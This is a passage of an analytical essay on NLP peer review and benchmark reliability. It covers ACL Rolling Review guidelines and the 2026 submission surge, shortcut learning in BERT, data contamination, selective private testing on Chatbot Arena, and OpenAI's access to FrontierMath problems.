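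Rogers and colleagues could not tell whether their matching had caused this or whether the field had become more interested in efficiency, and the report has no comparable figures from an earlier conference. Authors were also about equally likely to complain about a review whether or not the chairs had matched the reviewer to the type of contribution. If matching solved the problem, one would expect fewer complaints about the matched reviewers.

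The new scores did not make reviewers more consistent either. The chairs measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was about 0.32 for soundness and 0.31 for excitement, against 0.32 for the single overall score at EMNLP 2022 and 0.35 at another conference in 2023. When the chairs reduced the scores to a yes or a no, all three reviewers gave the same verdict on soundness for 54% of papers and on excitement for 44%. The chairs took the higher agreement on soundness, which was clearest among accepted papers, as a sign that specific questions help. But most papers get a yes for soundness, so reviewers often agree by chance, and the advantage disappears after correcting for this (0.22 against 0.23).

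### Has reviewing changed?

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main NLP conferences, now tells reviewers that "SOTA results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution". An engineering paper may instead improve efficiency, interpretability or fairness, among other things, and the lack of a record score is not an issue unless the authors claim one. Under a newer guideline, reviewers may ask for a comparison with a closed model such as ChatGPT only where it bears directly on the authors' claim, since outsiders know little about how companies built these models and can't rule out that the test questions were in their training data.

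Since October 2024 authors have been able to report breaches of these guidelines, and since May 2025 "highly irresponsible" reviewers may lose the right to submit papers to the next round. That penalty is for extremely terse, unprofessional or machine-written reviews, so a reviewer who politely demands a state-of-the-art score would be unlikely to receive it. The overall score, which Rogers and Augenstein wanted to abolish, returned in February 2025 alongside the other two scores.

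It is much harder to show that reviewers behave differently. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, examined reviews from 2022, after the list of shortcuts had entered the guidelines. GPT-4 picked out suspicious passages, and trained annotators labeled 500 of them. Reviewers were still using the shortcuts, most often asking for extra experiments without justification. Complaints about novelty and about language errors came next, so the demand for SOTA was at least not the main problem by then. Without similar labels for reviews from before the guidelines, nobody can say whether that demand had become rarer. The guidelines were also hard to apply. Two doctoral students with reviewing experience often disagreed about which shortcut a passage contained (their agreement was 0.31 on a scale like the one above). Their agreement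 rose to 0.52 only after the team expanded the descriptions and added examples.

Purkayastha and colleagues also had two pairs of doctoral students rewrite the same 50 reviews. One pair had only the official guidelines, while the other also saw which passages contained which shortcut. Judges preferred the second pair's version 70% of the time and the first pair's 25% of the time, both for being constructive and for being well justified. The test had only four writers, and rewriting somebody else's review is easier than giving up one's own objection. Still, the result supports Rogers and Augenstein's suspicion that a general list of bad habits is not enough, and that reviewers benefit from having the specific sentence pointed out.

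### The surge of 2026

Pointing at the sentence takes time, and reviewers and area chairs had much less of it for each paper in 2026. According to ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), submissions rose from 10,518 in the January round to 17,087 in May, while the number of reviewers rose only from 8,633 to 10,636. With three reviews per paper, the average load rose from about 3.7 reviews to 4.8. The number of area chairs, who are supposed to judge authors' complaints, hardly changed, so each handled about 12 papers instead of 7. The editors lowered the qualifications for reviewers and assigned extra reviews to authors with several submissions, and acknowledged that the quality of reviewing might suffer.

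Rogers and Augenstein say this is when people fall back on shortcuts. A less experienced reviewer with more papers to read has more reason to look for the bold number in the table. The submission figures can't show whether reviewers did so in May, but there are other signs of how much overworked reviewers miss. In the final checks for its 2026 conference, ACL found over 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent publications.

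Kenneth Church (2020) argued in *Emerging trends* that the problem was less too many submissions than random reviewing, which itself leads to more submissions. This is plausible, since authors who think their paper was rejected by chance have reason to submit it again. But at ACL 2023 only 754 of the 4,559 papers submitted directly to the conference were declared resubmissions, so repeat attempts were not the main source of the load then. In May 2026, 38% of submissions came from authors with no available publication record, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026).

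Under that policy, which took effect with the October round, the organisers review only as many papers as they have reviewers for. Each submission must come with a qualified person who will vouch for it and review other papers, and submissions without one enter a lottery for the remaining places. No author may submit more than 20 papers in a round, or more than five as first author. The policy addresses reviewers' lack of time, a cause of bad reviewing, rather than only the shortcuts they take as a result. But the organisers will turn away some newcomers' papers unread, regardless of their merits or scores.

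Software may take over some of the work of pointing out reviewers' shortcuts. In May ACL Rolling Review offered reviewers REVAS, an optional tool that checks a draft review for ten of the listed shortcuts, including the demand for SOTA, and leaves the reviewer to decide what to change. In a smaller trial in March, before it covered the shortcuts, the tool flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. The revised reviews were better by the tool's own measure, which is weak evidence. The organisers plan to check whether authors complain less, which would be a better test.

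Ehud Reiter, who edits one of ACL's journals, doubts that 17,000 papers can be reviewed carefully in three months. In *What is the purpose of ACL conferences?* (2026) he proposes two reviewers per paper instead of three, little or no discussion with authors, and a higher acceptance rate. Reviewers would then have to choose between near-equal papers less often, so they would have less need for a tiebreaker. Rogers and Augenstein had ruled out simply accepting more papers, because hiring and grant committees use a conference's selectivity as evidence of quality. Reiter would welcome the loss of prestige. He suspects that much of the surge in submissions comes from people who need publications to show those committees, and hopes they would go elsewhere.

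## Do leaderboards still show real progress?

Rogers complained in 2019 that even an accurate leaderboard score doesn't show what produced it. Other critics say that scores overstate ability, because a model can find the right answers without having the skill the test is named after. Publishing the training compute would help with the first problem but not the second.

Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise benchmark scores. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes the near-perfect scores on many recent benchmarks partly to more capable models and partly to test data that has probably entered their training. Readers can't distinguish these two causes from the score alone.

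### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao tested BERT on argument comprehension. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, and the model has to pick the assumption that makes the argument work. For example, one argument claims that Google isn't a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. This works only if other search engines don't redirect to Google. Random guessing would score 50%. The previous best model had reached 71%, and BERT reached 77%.

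Niven and Kao distrusted this result and tested it, as Benjamin Heinzerling describes in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*. They found that a single word such as "not" in one of the assumptions predicted the correct choice better than chance. When they hid the claim and the reason, leaving no argument to reason about, BERT still chose correctly 71% of the time, which equals the previous record for the whole question. They then built a version of the dataset in which these words no longer predicted the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. They concluded that their own record was meaningless and "should be discarded".

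That finding covered one dataset and a model from 2018. Samuel Bowman, the GLUE co-creator whom Rogers credited in her post, later warned that researchers were stretching such findings too far. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) discusses a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically added distracting text to the passages in SQuAD, the predecessor of SQuAD 2.0. The added text caused errors in the models of the time but did not mislead people. Four years later, papers were still citing the result as evidence of a weakness in current systems, although newer models did much better on the same questions. The scores below give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

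| Model | Year | Original questions | Altered questions, set 1 | Altered questions, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The score rose by 8 points on the original questions and by 30 and 27 points on the altered ones. Someone who followed only the ordinary benchmark would have underestimated the progress. The weakness had shrunk, but XLNet still lost 12 to 20 points because of text that doesn't fool people.

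Part of the trouble is that careful analysis takes time. Bowman sampled ten of the papers that analysed pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Readers of such papers would compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones, which could perform far worse. On one small test of Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, got 96%.

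Bowman also objects to reading much into low scores on tests that researchers assemble from questions a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero by construction, however good it is. Bowman still considers hype a real problem. Niven and Kao's method of removing the cues is still a good check on any new record, but their result for BERT doesn't predict how a later model would do.

### Publishing what a score cost

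Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that a model's size and speed matter to its users, while a leaderboard ranks models by accuracy alone. An extreme case is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, which they note set records on several tasks but was for some time too impractical for most people to use. To find out which trade-offs users would accept, they suggest asking how much users would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 milliseconds to 100, or recording which models users choose and inferring their preferences. The answers would differ between groups, since someone who programs multiplayer games needs speed more than a researcher who is trying to satisfy a reviewer.

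Mitch Gordon, in a blog post that cites Rogers's, wants to change what counts as a record. The error of a neural model tends to fall along a power law, roughly

error = a × C⁻ᵇ,

where C is the compute (or the amount of data), a sets the overall level of error and b determines how quickly extra resources reduce it. A leaderboard entry is a single point on this curve, and one point can't determine both a and b. If one method has a lower a and another a higher b, the first wins in small training runs and the second in large ones. Gordon's example is machine translation, where older systems that piece together stored phrases beat neural networks when there is little text to learn from, and lose to them when there is a lot.

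Gordon therefore asks authors to report scores at several levels of data and compute, and benchmark organisers to provide training sets in several fixed sizes. The aim is "SOTA scaling, not SOTA scores". A team that repeats its training with a tenth and a hundredth of the compute uses only 11% more compute in total. A group without the resources for a full-size run could also publish results from smaller runs. However, some methods help only in large runs, so results from small runs can mislead.

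Some benchmarks now account for the cost of running a model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, counts a solution only if running the model on that problem cost at most $300 at the developer's standard prices.

This gives developers a reason to make their models cheaper to run, an incentive that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found missing from leaderboards. The limit helps much less with Rogers's question, because it leaves out the data and compute used to train the model. A model can become cheaper to run because of a better design, but also because its developer trained a smaller model for longer or accepted a lower profit.

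### The case for benchmarks

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt agrees with the usual criticisms of benchmarks but defends benchmarks anyway. Statisticians would have kept the test questions secret, but machine learning researchers put them online and competed on them for years, which in theory should have ruined the results. Yet the field made most of its progress by improving leaderboard scores, and Hardt argues that anyone who accepts this progress as real must also accept that benchmarks in some sense worked.

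The evidence comes mostly from image recognition. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, was the central benchmark of the 2010s. Researchers later built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data and trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies don't carry over, even between similar datasets, so Hardt regards rankings as the real product of a benchmark.

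That is a good answer to the complaint that leaderboards overstate ability, at least for someone choosing between two designs, because the order can be right even when every score is too high. It also answers Rogers's complaint for the ImageNet years, because if designs keep their order when researchers retrain them all on the same new data, the order reflects the designs. But it depends on researchers being able to give every model the same training data, a condition Rogers found missing in 2019.

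Hardt thinks this loss is one of three causes of a current crisis. Models now learn from large parts of the internet, and nobody outside the company that trained a model knows how much of that text resembled the test. A worse model may score higher because it trained on more text like the test. Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task-specific examples before testing it. This would make the ranking fairer, but the models' earlier training would still differ, so the ranking wouldn't show whether design or scale had produced the better model.

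The second cause is that benchmarks now combine many tasks into one ranking, which creates problems familiar from voting systems. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third, so A leads. Then two weak models enter, which lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A now has places 1, 1 and 4, and B has 2, 2 and 1, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

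Finally, Hardt worries that models are getting too good for people to grade. Using other models as judges is of limited help because they favor their own answers. When the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, avoids fixed questions altogether. Visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. On the site's scale,

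P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points to about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publishing only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, their ratings would have differed by chance because each rests on a limited number of votes, so the highest would on average have been too high.

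Singh and colleagues tried this themselves. They submitted the same model twice and got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the first difference is within the margin of error. It is, but a company allowed to choose the higher of two ratings can still gain four places by chance.

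The operators have a better case on the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues found a large advantage in their simulation, but its size depended on how much they assumed the versions would vary. Their paper gives both about 100 points for ten versions and about 50 points for 20. LMArena estimates an advantage of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which then fades as new votes come in.

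New votes remove luck, but a company can also select or train a model to suit the tastes of the site's visitors. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% together. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

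LMArena replies that the result can't be translated into Arena ratings because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and has a language model judge the answers. The objection is fair, although the two rankings usually agree closely. Several of Singh's co-authors disclose that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let companies test several versions privately, but a model tested this way gets only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. This removes most of the effect of luck. Singh and colleagues had also asked for a public limit on the number of versions and for every score to be published, but the rules require neither.

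Ehud Reiter writes in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* (2025) that the affair disappointed him because Arena was one of the two leaderboards he most respected. The other was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can resolve real bug reports and feature requests. An outside researcher who ran SWE-bench on OpenAI's o1 got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter also suspects that OpenAI revised the benchmark in a way that suited its models, but he offers no proof and concedes that the revisions fixed real faults.

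### Had the model seen the questions?

In *Position* (2024), a revised version of their 2023 position paper, Rogers and Sasha Luccioni question the common claim that large language models hold the state of the art. Whether they do depends largely on which record one means. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 after seeing only a few examples of each task, while the much smaller RoBERTa scored 84.6 after fine-tuning. Rogers and Luccioni also repeat Rogers's older point that most leaderboards don't compare like with like.

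Rogers and Luccioni's main worry is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test material. A public index already listed 375 entries on affected benchmarks and models, and one study found that GPT models did better on old benchmarks than on new ones. Writing new questions may not be enough, because they can closely resemble something in the training data. In three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets, which are tiny compared with a language model's training data. Thousands of researchers had also sent OpenAI their trickiest test cases by trying them on GPT-3, and until spring 2023 the company could by default train on them. Rogers and Luccioni conclude that researchers shouldn't use closed models as the standard for comparison.

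This is a strong argument about what outsiders can verify. It doesn't show that any particular score is too high, or by how much. Finding that out requires questions that the developer certainly didn't have.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, and received it before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch was free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them didn't know, and Epoch blamed its own poor communication. In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said there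 was a verbal agreement not to use the material for training.

Rogers takes OpenAI's access to the problems as a sign that knowledge of the specific task is what really makes language models work. If a company with so much talent "opts to resort to such tricks", she writes in ICLR Blogposts, such knowledge must be the best strategy. She thinks this holds even if OpenAI used the problems only to help choose other training data, which a promise not to train on them might still allow.

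OpenAI had access to some of the benchmark's solutions, but that doesn't show whether it benefited from them. If it did, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it had than on the rest. Epoch made this comparison for two later models. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark.

| Model | Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
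| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the first result as "no evidence of over-fitting", and Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro statistically significant. Epoch ran these tests itself, which also partly addresses Rogers's reluctance to believe scores companies report for their own closed models.

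The comparison is limited because the held-out part of Tier 4 had only 20 problems, which may have been easier than the rest, and because OpenAI had the questions in Tiers 1–3 even where it lacked the solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a later update to the benchmark dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The results also provide no evidence about o3, the model at the centre of the original dispute. Rogers was right to object to the secrecy, but nothing here suggests that the access inflated the later scores.

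One success by GPT-5.4 Pro does support Rogers and Luccioni's warning about new questions. It solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

### Problems without an answer key

Classic reasoning tests use written questions that are easy to grade and take an expert a few hours. Greg Burnham calls these tests obsolete in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), and the replacements he suggests include tasks beyond the best human experts. If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in the training data.

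FrontierMath Erdős follows this plan with 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The model has 72 hours for each problem and no internet access.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. By 29 October, 17 had been solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. We can't tell from the count how much of the difference came from a better model, a bigger budget or human help.

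According to Epoch AI, none of the tested models had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, and nobody had solved any of the problems by then, so leaked answers can't explain GPT-6 Astra's two successes. Word cues can't explain them either, because Lean accepts only a complete proof. At least in mathematics, the rise in scores reflects some real ability. Rogers's question about causes is still open, because checking a proof doesn't show outsiders what data, compute or method enabled the model to find it.

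Mathematicians have also started to use these models in their own work. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of that rise may be because authors have become more willing to mention AI use, and only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a whole job. Burnham, in his newsletter for Epoch AI, finds it obvious that AI systems don't "just work" on every practical task from start to finish, and thinks reasoning tests can help show why they fail. An accurate coding benchmark, for example, could still be a poor guide to how much finished software a company will release. It measures whether a model can complete a task that somebody has already chosen and described, but a release also depends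 on people deciding what to build, reviewing the code and making the parts work together.
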